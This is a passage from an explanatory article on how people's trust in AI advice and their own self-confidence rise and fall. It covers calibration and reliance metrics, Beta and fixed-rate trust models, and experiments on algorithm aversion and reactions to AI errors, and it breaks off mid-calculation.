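# Swings between overconfidence and underconfidence when people work with AI, and what they do to decisions

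## What do trust, confidence and calibration mean here, and how are they measured?

People who use an artificial intelligence (AI) system to help them make decisions judge two things: how far they can depend on the AI, and how good their own judgement is. Both assessments change with experience. Researchers have studied how the first changes for more than thirty years, starting with factory automation. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes a 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant and rate their trust in its pumps after every trial. Ratings rose slowly while the pumps worked and dropped sharply both times one failed. Later experiments studied trust in diagnostic software, image classifiers and chatbots.

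Some researchers use "trust" for what others call "reliance". Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on decisions made with AI advice and found no agreed way to measure whether people depend on the AI at the right moments.

### Twenty decisions

A moderator at a travel website decides whether hotel reviews are genuine or fake. For each review, she gives her own answer and estimates how likely it is to be right. She then sees the AI's advice, gives a final answer, and rates her trust in the AI from 0 to 100. She normally gets no outcome feedback, meaning that nobody tells her the correct answer afterwards. But after she changes her answer on review 7 from "genuine" to "fake" on the AI's advice, the guest writes in with a receipt for the stay. She ignores the AI for the next six reviews and is wrong twice when the AI is right. No more complaints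 arrive, and by the end of the morning she is accepting all of the AI's advice again.

| Review | Her first answer | Her self-confidence | AI's advice | Her final answer | Trust afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 80% | right | right | 78 |
| 2 | wrong | 60% | right | right | 79 |
| 3 | right | 60% | right | right | 80 |
| 4 | right | 80% | right | right | 80 |
| 5 | wrong | 80% | right | right | 82 |
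| 6 | right | 60% | right | right | 82 |
| 7 | right | 80% | wrong | wrong | 52 |
| 8 | right | 60% | right | right | 50 |
| 9 | wrong | 60% | right | wrong | 49 |
| 10 | right | 80% | right | right | 51 |
| 11 | right | 60% | wrong | right | 50 |
| 12 | wrong | 80% | right | wrong | 52 |
| 13 | right | 60% | right | right | 54 |
| 14 | right | 80% | right | right | 59 |
| 15 | wrong | 60% | wrong | wrong | 64 |
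| 16 | right | 80% | right | right | 68 |
| 17 | wrong | 80% | right | right | 72 |
| 18 | right | 60% | wrong | wrong | 75 |
| 19 | right | 80% | right | right | 77 |
| 20 | right | 60% | right | right | 79 |

Trust is the moderator's attitude towards the AI, which the last column records. Reliance is whether she follows the advice, checks it or rejects it. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party and reliance as acting on that party's advice. Trust and reliance often rise and fall together, but they don't have to. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a bank customer who distrusts the adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option available. Someone can also trust an adviser in general but reject a particular recommendation.

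Self-confidence is the moderator's estimate of how likely it is that a particular answer of her own is right. Self-assessment is her estimate of how well she did on the whole task. Suppose she guesses that she got 17 of the 20 reviews right, but she got 15. She is overconfident about herself by ten percentage points, though the score she misjudged reflects both her judgement and the AI's. She would have scored 14 without the AI, and the AI would have scored 16 without her.

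Many systems also display AI confidence, a number or a phrase such as "fairly sure" attached to each answer. The moderator's tool has none.

Trust is the hardest of these to measure. Yang and colleagues had 75 people complete 40 trials in which they picked which of two pictures they had seen before, with help from a decision aid that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. After each trial, participants moved a slider between "I don't trust it at all" and "I trust it completely". At the end they filled in two longer questionnaires, one of which includes an item on whether the aid is deceptive. Participants with the 80% aid averaged 74 on their last slider rating, but only 54 and 56 on the questionnaires minutes later. So a trust score means little outside its own scale. It also isn't a probability, since someone who sets the slider to 74 doesn't necessarily think the AI is right 74% of the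 time. To find out whether people overestimate the AI, researchers have to ask them what percentage of the time they think it is right.

### Calibration and discrimination

Once people do state a percentage, it is possible to check it. Confidence is well calibrated when it matches accuracy, so that answers given at 70% turn out right 70% of the time. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups by stated confidence, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

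ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

where n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the number of answers in all. A score of zero is perfect.

The moderator gave ten of her first answers at 80% confidence and ten at 60%, and seven in each group were right. Her ECE is therefore (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.80| + (10/20) × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.10. Her mean confidence and her accuracy are both 70%, even though she was overconfident by ten percentage points on the answers she felt surer of and underconfident by ten on the others. ECE ignores the direction of each gap, so the signed difference between mean confidence and accuracy is worth reporting next to it.

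Her more serious problem is that she is right equally often whether she feels more or less sure. Her confidence lacks discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this metacognitive sensitivity and measure it with the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 means that confidence separates right from wrong answers no better than chance, and 1 means perfect separation.

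Three invented colleagues, each also right on 14 reviews out of 20, show how loosely calibration and discrimination hang together.

| Person | Stated confidence and results | Mean confidence | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | 80% on ten (7 right), 60% on ten (7 right) | 70% | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Colleague A | 70% on all twenty (14 right) | 70% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Colleague B | 90% on ten (9 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | 70% | 0 | 0.74 |
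| Colleague C | 60% on fourteen (all right), 55% on six (all wrong) | 58.5% | 0.45 | 1.00 |

Colleague A is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which answers are wrong. Colleague C's confidence numbers are far off, but anyone who knew the pattern could use them to separate C's right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. Poor calibration like C's is also easier to fix, at least in machines. Li and Steyvers note that developers can often correct an AI's calibration afterwards by rescaling its scores, whereas improving discrimination usually requires changing the model or its training.

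Discrimination matters here because the moderator has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. In Li and Steyvers's model, a person does best by choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right. To do that, they need confidence that tends to be higher when they are right than when they are wrong. Someone who is 70% sure of every answer can't tell which ones to give up, and must rely on the AI's confidence to decide.

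Twenty judgements are enough to show how the calculation works, but too few to establish whether someone is well calibrated. A person who is right 80% of the time when they say they are 80% confident will still get seven or fewer out of ten such answers right about a third of the time, so the moderator's apparent overconfidence at 80% could easily be luck.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance means following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance means rejecting it when it is right. To identify either one clearly, a researcher needs to record the person's first answer, then the advice, then the final answer. Without the first answer, the researcher can't tell whether the advice changed the person's answer. For example, the moderator is ignoring the AI at reviews 8, 10 and 13, but in a log of only final answers she would still appear to agree with it.

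Schemmer and colleagues therefore count only cases where the first answer and the advice differ in correctness, which leaves four outcomes:

| First answer | Advice | Final answer | Outcome | Moderator's reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wrong | right | right | correct AI reliance | 2, 5, 17 |
| wrong | right | wrong | under-reliance | 9, 12 |
| right | wrong | right | correct self-reliance | 11 |
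| right | wrong | wrong | over-reliance | 7, 18 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often a person ends up with the right answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's advice was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the AI's advice was wrong.

RAIR = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

RSR = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

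The ideal score is 1 on both measures. The moderator scores 3/5 = 0.60 on the first and 1/3 = 0.33 on the second. Neither measure counts her other twelve reviews.

Of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used these outcomes, ten used an older scheme based only on the advice and the final answer, and two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. The choice of scheme affects the results considerably. Under the older scheme, the moderator rejected right advice in 2 cases out of 16, or 12.5%, because that scheme credits her with accepting right advice on every review that she and the AI both got right from the start. The newer scheme leaves those reviews out, so the figure is 2 out of 5, or 40%. Review 15, where she and the AI independently made the same mistake, counts as over-reliance in the older scheme but is not counted in the newer one. Comparing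 over-reliance figures from two experiments without checking which scheme each used is likely to mislead.

RAIR and RSR are most informative together, because they add up to 1 for someone who switches to the AI's answer equally often whether the advice is right or wrong. A sum above 1 means the person is picking out good advice to some extent. Schemmer and colleagues tested 200 people on hotel reviews much like the moderator's, with an AI that was right on exactly half of the reviews shown. With plain advice, RAIR was 30% and RSR 72%. Participants therefore also kept their first answer about 70% of the time when it was wrong and the AI was right. This looks more like a habit of sticking with one's first answer than an ability to tell good advice from bad, though the paper takes the high RSR as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. When the AI also highlighted the words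 behind its verdict, RAIR rose to 39% while RSR stayed about level at 69%, so that group did distinguish good advice from bad a little.

People's reliance on an AI can also change a lot when its accuracy stays the same. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025), 46 people tried to tell colds, influenza and dengue fever apart with help from two AI models, each right on 30 of the 60 cases shown. One model was trained on balanced data. The other was trained on data with far too many dengue cases and tended to suggest dengue. RAIR averaged 0.55 with the balanced model and 0.12 with the skewed one, while RSR rose from 0.58 to 0.75. Participants seem to have noticed the skewed model's pattern of errors and then rejected much of its good advice along with the bad.

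### What counts as a swing

Splitting the moderator's morning at the points where her behaviour changed shows a pattern that is not visible in her overall rates. Her RAIR is 1 and her RSR is 0 up to review 7. From review 8 to 13 her RAIR is 0 and her RSR is 1, and from review 14 they return to their first values. Each figure rests on only one or two cases. She accepted all the advice, then none of it, then all of it again, without ever sorting good advice from bad. Her overall RAIR of 0.60 would suggest that she was moderately open-minded, but she was not at any time that morning.

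Her trust changed in the same way. Kraus, Scholz and colleagues (2019), in *The More You Know*, found a similar pattern in automated driving, where trust fell after a malfunction and recovered once the system ran without errors. Trust swings, or oscillates, when it moves one way and then back at least once, each time by more than the measurement error in the ratings. The same test applies to self-confidence.

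The nearest guide to the size of this error comes from ratings of emotion. *Assessing the reliability of single-item momentary affective measurements in experience sampling* (Dejonckheere, Demeyer and colleagues, 2022) repeated a question within the same short survey and compared the two answers. Error came to almost a tenth of the scale and about 27% of the variation in the ratings. *Chasing consistency* (Vanhasbroeck, Vanbelle and colleagues, 2023) used a different method that would suit trust experiments well. In it, 1,398 people played a game of wins and losses and rated their feelings after every round. They weren't told that the same sequence of 28 outcomes ran five times. If feelings follow outcomes, identical outcomes should bring similar ratings, and any differences are mostly noise. Consistency was moderate to good, and the type of rating scale made no difference.

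This calculation assumes that trust ratings are about as noisy as emotion ratings, with a standard deviation of 10 points out of 100, though trust may well be steadier than mood. The difference between two ratings then has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14, and only a gap of more than 1.96 × 14, or about 28 points, would be hard to explain by error alone. The moderator's fall from 82 to 49 exceeds that threshold, and her climb back to 79 just exceeds it. But picking out the highest and lowest ratings afterwards exaggerates the swings, so it is safer to compare averages. Her first six ratings average 80, the six after the complaint 51, and the last six 72.5. If the errors are independent, a gap between averages of six needs to exceed only about 11 points, and both of hers do.

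In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, a single piece of correct advice raised trust by 1 to 2 points on average, and a single piece of wrong advice lowered it by 4 to 5. Changes that small can be detected across 75 people, but in one person's ratings they would be indistinguishable from random variation.

Several other patterns can look like a swing. A person whose trust starts at 95 and settles at 80 after some errors has made a correction, and has learnt something if 80 is closer to what the AI deserves. Drift is a slow change in one direction, with no reversal. A noisy scale produces many reversals, but they are small and unrelated to what the AI has just done. Learning is harder to tell apart from a swing, because a learner can overshoot and come back. A swing therefore needs at least one reversal, but a single reversal is rather weak evidence that a person is unstable. Repeated reversals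 that do not shrink while the AI's accuracy stays the same are much stronger evidence. If the AI itself gets worse and then better, trust should fall and rise with it.

Most of the older studies measured trust with a single rating at the end, which would show none of this. The moderator finishes on 79, but so would a colleague who stayed at 79 all morning or one who climbed there from 40. Adding a rating at the start does not help, because she began on 78 and the two ratings would show a change of only one point. Detecting a reversal requires at least three ratings, close enough together that trust cannot drop and recover between two of them.

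*Evaluating Effects of User Experience and System Transparency on Trust in Automation* (Yang, Unhelkar and colleagues, 2017) found that the average area under the curve of repeated ratings captured trust across an entire session better than a questionnaire at the end. The moderator's average is 67, which is lower than her final rating and reflects her whole morning more fairly. But the average doesn't show swings, because someone whose rating stayed at 67 all morning would have the same average.

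## How far does one right or wrong answer move trust, and how far should it?

A user learns much more about a tool from an error when the tool is new than when it has already given a thousand good answers. Guo and Yang (2020) built a model of trust on this idea in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*.

### A running count

In the model, a person keeps two totals, α for the AI's successes and β for its failures. Trust is the share that successes make up:

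trust = α / (α + β)

The Beta model represents trust as the mean of a beta distribution, a probability curve for quantities between 0 and 1. This mean is α / (α + β). Each success adds an amount w_s to α, and each failure adds w_f to β. The starting values of α and β represent what the person believed beforehand. Someone who starts with both at 200 has the same trust, 0.5, as someone who starts with both at 2, but needs a hundred times as much evidence to shift it by the same amount.

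Suppose α and β both start at 2, each success adds 1 to α, and each failure adds 2 to β. After four successes α is 6, so trust is 6/8 = 0.75. One failure then raises β to 4 and lowers trust to 6/10 = 0.60. After forty successes trust is 42/44 = 0.95, and one failure lowers it only to 42/46 = 0.91.

With the longer record, trust falls less but takes longer to recover. β doubles from 2 to 4 in both cases, so α must also double for trust to return to its earlier level. That takes 6 more successes after the short record and 42 after the long one.

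Guo and Yang chose this model because it reproduces three regularities from earlier experiments. The first is continuity, meaning that trust now depends on trust a moment ago. Negativity bias is the tendency of failures to move trust further than successes do. Stabilisation means that trust settles as someone keeps using the same AI, because each new answer is a smaller part of the total. If the AI is right with probability p, trust settles at

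p·w_s / (p·w_s + (1 − p)·w_f)

With equal weights, this is p, so a person who wants their trust to match the accuracy of an unchanging AI should count successes and failures equally. With the weights in the example, trust in an AI that is right 80% of the time settles at 0.67, and further experience does not close the gap.

However, people can react more strongly to failures than to successes even when they weight both equally. At a trust of 0.8, a person with equal weights loses four times as much trust from a failure as they gain from a success, because 0.8 is four times as far from 0 as from 1. In the picture-recognition experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice moved trust about three times as far as right advice when the participant's own answers were right throughout (3.7 points against 1.2). When the participant's answers were wrong throughout, the ratio was 2.6. Someone with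 equal weights and a trust of about 0.75 would show a similar ratio.

The better evidence for a real bias comes from fitting the weights to each person's ratings. Guo and Yang used data from 39 people who looked for threats in images from four simulated drones, helped by a detector that was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials. For most of them, the fitted weight on failures (w_f) was larger than the weight on successes (w_s). But this result depends on treating a trust rating as a probability. A person who never sets the slider above 70, whatever the AI does, would appear to be counting failures double.

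The model's predictions missed the actual ratings by only about 7 points out of 100, which suggests that trust ratings have less noise than the 10 points assumed for the moderator. Guo and Yang also found some people, whom they call oscillators, whose trust fluctuates far more than the model allows.

### Trust that never settles

Another simple learner moves a fixed fraction of the way towards each new result:

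new trust = old trust + r × (result − old trust)

The result is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and r is the learning rate. If r is fixed, the thousandth answer gets the same weight as the first. The Beta model can be written in the same form, but its learning rate shrinks with experience. In the example above, the rate for a failure is 0.20 after four successes and 0.04 after forty.

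| Learner (all start at 0.5) | After 4 successes | Then one failure | After 40 successes | Then one failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta model, w_s = 1, w_f = 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Fixed rate, r = 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Fixed rate, r = 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

Average trust still ends up at p, but individual ratings keep moving around it. To see how much, let V be the long-run variance of trust. Each step keeps a fraction 1 − r of the old trust and adds r times a new result, which has variance p(1 − p). Once trust has reached its long-run pattern, the variance is the same before and after a step, so

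V = (1 − r)²·V + r²·p(1 − p)

which gives

V = p(1 − p)·r / (2 − r)

For an AI that is right 80% of the time, the standard deviation of trust is about 0.17 with r = 0.3 and 0.06 with r = 0.05. The faster learner's trust varies about as much as an average of the last six answers, and the slower learner's varies about as much as an average of the last 39.

So trust can swing widely while the AI stays the same. If a person with r = 0.3 starts with trust at 0.8, two failures in a row lower it to 0.39, and five successes then raise it to 0.90. An AI with 80% accuracy produces a run of two or more failures about three times in every hundred answers. The resulting reversals repeat without shrinking, which would count as strong evidence of a swing, but they can happen without any emotional reaction or change of mood.

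A high learning rate helps when the AI changes, as chatbots do whenever a developer updates them. Suppose that after forty straight successes the AI starts getting half its answers wrong. The person in the Beta example needs about 39 more answers before their trust drops below 0.6, while the fixed-rate learner with r = 0.3 typically needs about five. Whether someone's trust swings too much therefore depends on how often the AI's accuracy changes.

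*Learning to Trust* (2026) estimated learning rates from people who saw an AI's answers and stated confidence. With an overconfident AI, the rate for their baseline trust was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. These rates are high, but they aren't strictly comparable with r here because the model used to estimate them also allows for people learning how to read the AI's confidence. The asymmetry also depended on the AI. In another condition, baseline trust moved more after right answers, with a rate of 0.51. People seem to react most to whichever result is more informative about the particular AI, which is hard to explain with a fixed bias against failure.

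### How much movement is too much?

A general test for excessive changes of mind comes from economics. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, consider a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs strictly by the rules of probability. If b is the person's belief that some statement is true, then

movement = the sum of (new b − old b)² over all the changes

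uncertainty = b(1 − b)

Uncertainty is greatest at b = 0.5 and zero when the person is sure. Augenblick and Rabin prove that a Bayesian's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty, whatever kind of evidence arrives. So people should change their minds only as much as they learn. Someone who keeps changing their mind a lot without becoming any surer is probably overreacting, or forgetting what they knew before.

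Suppose the moderator's company has installed either a good version of the tool, which is right 90% of the time, or a poor one, which is right 60% of the time. She thinks the two are equally likely, and she checks one answer.

| Result | Chance | Her belief that it is the good version | Squared movement | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| AI wrong | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
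| Average | | 0.50 | 0.03 | 0.22 |

Her uncertainty falls on average from 0.25 to 0.22, and this reduction of 0.03 equals the average squared movement in her belief. She is right to change her belief by 0.30 after a wrong answer and by only 0.10 after a right one. Errors are four times as common with the poor version, while right answers are only one and a half times as common with the good one, so an error is much stronger evidence about which version she has.

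Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to more than three thousand forecasters who updated their probabilities for nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Forecasters whose beliefs moved a lot on one event tended to show the same pattern on others, so excess movement looks like a fairly stable personal trait. However, none of the forecasters were judging an AI.

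The test can't be applied directly to trust ratings, because it requires the probability of something that is either true or false. Asking people for a percentage instead only partly solves this, because their answer is an expected value, an average over all the accuracies they think possible. For expected values, Augenblick and Rabin show that movement should equal the reduction in variance. A researcher would therefore need to know how unsure each person is about their estimate, which can't be worked out from a single number. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (2021) explains how to run the test on a group, by computing movement minus uncertainty reduction for many people and checking whether the average differs from zero.

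Even so, the equality sets a ceiling on expected movement. A person who starts with α = β = 2 and counts successes and failures equally has an initial variance of 0.05. If the AI never changes, their total expected movement can't exceed 0.05, however many answers they see. The fixed-rate learner with r = 0.3 moves by about 0.017 per answer when p is 0.8, and passes that ceiling in about three answers. With r = 0.05, it takes about 120. The highest possible starting variance is 0.25, for someone who thinks the AI is either always right or always wrong. The faster learner passes even that in about 15 answers, so a learning rate of 0.3 is far too high for an AI that doesn't change.

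Noise in the ratings makes it hard to apply this to real people. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) calculates that random reporting error adds twice its variance to the movement at every step, which makes a rational person appear to overreact. An error of 7 points out of 100 would add about 0.01 per rating, which is more than half the true movement of the fast learner and over twenty times that of the slow one. Augenblick and Rabin are less worried, because small errors hardly affect their results and they consider large random errors a departure from rationality worth detecting. That may be reasonable for professional forecasts, but it is less so for ratings that someone gives by moving a slider forty times in ten minutes.

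### How people react to errors

People, unlike both learners, don't count every wrong answer the same. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, wrong advice lowered trust by 5.0 points when participants gave up a right answer because of it, and by 3.7 when they kept their own. The advice was equally bad in both cases, so here people were judging the AI partly by how things turned out for them. Right advice raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected a participant's mistake and by 1.2 when the participant had already been right. The AI's error in the moderator's review 7, where she dropped a right answer and then got a complaint, is the kind that lowers trust most.

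Some of the difference may arise simply because people are more likely to follow advice when their trust is high, and high trust has more room to drop.

The best-known claim about errors is that people forgive them in humans but not in machines. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to predict how well business students had done from their application files. Participants first saw 15 forecasts from a statistical model with the true results, made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, did both, or did neither. They then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Those who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it, even though it was more accurate. Across five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet they were still among the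 least likely to choose it. In the first study, choosing the model would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own forecasts.

Confidence in the model was 3.04 on a five-point scale among people with no experience of it and 2.49 among those who had watched it forecast. That drop could be reasonable, because the model missed by over 20 percentile places on average and people may well have expected better. But people were wrong to stay almost as confident in their own forecasts (2.70 against 2.47, a difference that was not statistically significant), which were worse than the model's.

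The Beta model suggests one reason. People have a lifetime of experience with their own judgement, so 15 more results shouldn't change their confidence in it much, while everything they know about the forecasting model comes from the last few minutes. If this is right, the difference should shrink when the human forecaster is a stranger, and it did in a later study in the same paper, where participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's. Seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it by 0.44, and seeing the stranger perform lowered confidence in the stranger by 0.32, both significant falls. People still turned away from the model more readily when choosing, so this is probably only part of the explanation.

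Aversion to algorithms also looks smaller and less general than it did in 2015. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025) combined 440 results from 76,142 people and found a small average aversion to AI, about a fifth of a standard deviation. The aversion varied with context and has been changing quickly. Most comparisons in such reviews concern willingness to use AI in general, not reactions to an error. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026) surveyed economic experiments from 2020 to 2026 and concluded that neither aversion to algorithms nor a preference for them describes people well.

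An error reduces trust more when the AI was confident. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023), people played a betting game with a simulated question-answering system. For each of 60 questions, they saw the AI's answer and its confidence, judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement, and then learnt the truth. One group was given confident wrong answers to questions 11 to 15. Afterwards, this group bet about 5 cents per question and judged the AI's answers correctly 78% of the time, compared with about 7 cents and 89% in a group that never saw such errors. Right answers given with low confidence also reduced bets, but by less.

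Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Immediate change in bet | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.8¢ | 92% |
| 1 | −0.5¢ (not significant) | 6.4¢ | 88% |
| 3 | −0.8¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% |
| 5 | −1.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% |
| 7 | −1.2¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% |
| 9 | −0.9¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% |

A single confident error had no clear effect, but the effect of five lasted to the end of the game, at least 25 questions later. With a fixed learning rate of r = 0.3, that effect would have almost disappeared by then, and even with r = 0.05 trust would have regained most of what it lost. This result is hard to reconcile with the high learning rates in *Learning to Trust*. A running count fits it better, because the total always includes the five failures.

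The people who saw five errors regained their ability to tell the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, since 90% of their later judgements were correct. But they kept betting less, and so earned less. Participants were betting on their own judgement of the AI, so a low bet could mean that they distrusted the AI or that they no longer felt able to tell when it was right. This might also explain why nine errors reduced bets less than five did, since people who had learnt that the AI's high confidence was misleading could bet with some assurance that it was wrong.

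Confident errors on one kind of question also lowered trust in the AI on another kind. When the AI made confident errors only on maths questions or only on trivia questions, bets fell by 0.9 cents on that kind and by 0.5 cents on the other. People apparently do something between keeping a single count for the whole AI, which would make bets on both kinds fall equally, and keeping completely separate counts, which would leave bets on the other kind unchanged.

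The two learners differ most in how they treat the order of events. The Beta model uses only the totals, so the timing of an error makes no difference, while a fixed-rate learner gives the most weight to the latest answer. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, showed 364 people a classifier that labelled 14 images. It made either no errors or one false alarm, which came at the start, at the end or at a random point. Participants played either military operators or social media moderators, and the false alarm was either severe or mild. They rated their trust once, after the last image, on a five-point scale.

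Trust averaged 3.11 when the error came first and 3.01 when it came last. With a learning rate of r = 0.3, an error on the last image would lower trust by 30 points out of 100 and one on the first image would barely lower it, but the observed difference is only 2.5 points. A learning rate near 0.05, or no effect of order at all, fits much better. Severity made more difference than order. When the error came last, trust was 2.72 if it was severe and 3.35 if it was mild. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

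Freel and colleagues' data only weakly support their conclusion that late, severe errors are especially damaging. When they left out the groups that saw no errors, the interaction between timing and severity was no longer significant. The significant differences they list don't include one between a severe error at the start and a severe error at the end, which would be the direct test of timing. With 16 groups of about 23 people each, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect. And because each person gave only one rating, we can't tell whether people who saw an early error lost trust and regained it or never lost much.

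Most of these experiments used systems that choose between fixed options. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested a tool that generates diagrams from written instructions. They showed 577 Americans ten attempts, of which one, three or five failed. The failures were either all on the simplest diagrams or all on the most complex ones. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves, with a reward of 50 cents for each correct diagram.

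Bids averaged 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five. If people simply bid what the chance was worth to them, these amounts imply success rates of 54%, 48% and 42%. They had just seen the tool succeed 90%, 70% or 50% of the time. The bids may have been low for several reasons, such as caution about losing money or doubts about writing good instructions, but they also responded very little to the evidence. A difference of 40 percentage points in the tool's record changed the implied success rate by only 12 points, whereas someone starting with α = β = 2 and counting evenly would have moved by 29. Dietvorst and colleagues found people giving up on a good model after seeing its errors, but the people here seem to have learnt too little from both errors and successes.

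Anthis and colleagues had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, since a tool that fails at something simple seems unpredictable. Bids were 23 cents after easy errors and 25 cents after hard ones, which was not a significant difference. But people's ratings of how useful they expected AI to be dropped slightly more after easy errors, so their attitudes may have shifted without much effect on what they would pay.

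After a bad answer, people may stop paying attention to an AI for a while. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), people could revise their beliefs about a series of images after seeing an AI's recommendations. When the AI had just contradicted something they were almost certain of, they changed their belief on the next image in 10.7% of cases, compared with 22.0% otherwise. Most of this gap comes from differences between people, because those who rarely change their minds are also most likely to dismiss the AI's advice as a mistake. When each person was compared only with themselves, the effect on whether they updated at all was no longer significant, though they still moved very slightly less towards the AI's advice. Other comparisons of behaviour after an error could be misleading for the same reason if they pool everyone together.

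People's own accounts of using chatbots vary more than the experiments suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, nearly all in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are false but plausible answers from a language model. Of those who used such tools, 49% said hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. People who reported no change may not have been bothered by the errors, or may have expected them from the start, and a few said they had always been sceptical. About one in nine said their trust depends on what is at stake, which a single rating would not capture. One person trusted the information fully when a mistake would not matter, but only 70% to 80% when the answer had to be correct.

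These survey responses rely on memory, and the survey itself changed some of them. It included an example of a hallucination, and at least two participants who had apparently never heard of the problem lost trust after reading it. One wrote that every answer an AI had ever given them now made them feel insecure. If trust were a running count of right and wrong answers, one error couldn't do that, because the earlier successes would still count. The example made this person doubt whether those earlier answers had been right.

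## How many people swing, and do they decide worse?

Besides the oscillators, whose trust ratings varied more than the Beta model can account for, Guo and Yang noticed that four of 39 people almost always reported very low trust. Two later experiments found the same groups. In the largest experiment, about one person in nine was an oscillator, and the oscillators scored as well as everyone else.

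### Sorting people into types

Guo and Yang described each person with two numbers. Misfit is the typical distance between the person's ratings and the model's predictions:

misfit = √(average of (rating − prediction)²)

The other number is the average natural logarithm of trust, with ratings on a scale from 0 to 1. Taking logarithms stretches the bottom of the scale, so people who report almost no trust end up far from everyone else. For example, the step from 0.05 to 0.5 becomes about five times as large as the step from 0.5 to 0.8.

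Guo and Yang then used k-means clustering, which divides people into a chosen number of groups so that each person is as close as possible to the centre of their own group. They chose three groups because a fourth would have made the groups only slightly tighter. Bayesian decision makers have low misfit and reasonably high trust, disbelievers have very low trust throughout, and oscillators have high misfit. "Bayesian" is a loose name, since it only means that the Beta model fits, and that model can perfectly fit someone who counts every failure double.

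*Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) found the same three groups among 45 people who searched 100 houses in a simulated town. At each house, a drone recommended either sending in an armoured robot vehicle or going straight in. Using the vehicle took about 10 seconds, but without it a soldier lost 5 points of health if there was a threat inside. Participants earned a bonus for finishing quickly with the soldier in good health, and they rated their trust after every house.

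The drone's software estimated each person's trust and chose recommendations partly to increase it, especially early on. People who gave different ratings could therefore get different advice, which may have caused some of the differences between the groups. The researchers also counted a recommendation as a failure whenever ignoring it would have turned out better, so advice to send the vehicle into a house that turned out to be empty was a failure, even if it was a sensible precaution.

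In the largest of the three experiments, Chung and Yang (2024) had 130 people complete 100 trials with a threat detector that was right 62% to 70% of the time.

| Type | People | Share | Average score out of 1,500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian decision makers | 91 | 70% | 1,082 |
| Disbelievers | 25 | 19% | 963 |
| Oscillators | 14 | 11% | 1,087 |

Allowing for chance in who took part, the true share of oscillators among similar people could be anywhere from about 7% to 17%. But the share also depends on the cutoff between an oscillator and an ordinary person with slightly erratic ratings, which varies from sample to sample. The average misfit was 7 points out of 100 in Guo and Yang's experiment and 13 in Bhat and colleagues', even though Bhat and colleagues corrected their model with real ratings twice as often. A person with average misfit in the second experiment would have been about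 one standard deviation above average in the first.

K-means will also divide any set of people into three groups, whether or not real gaps separate those groups. Researchers who clustered people on other features have found two types instead, such as a confident group and a sceptical one.

### What fourteen people can show

Oscillators did not appear to decide worse than Bayesian decision makers. They scored 5 points more, a trivial difference, and blindly followed the detector about as often, on 40% of trials compared with 42%.

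However, 14 people can't rule out a moderate difference. Let s be the standard deviation of individual scores. The difference between the averages of 14 people and 91 people then has a standard error of

s × √(1/14 + 1/91) ≈ 0.29s

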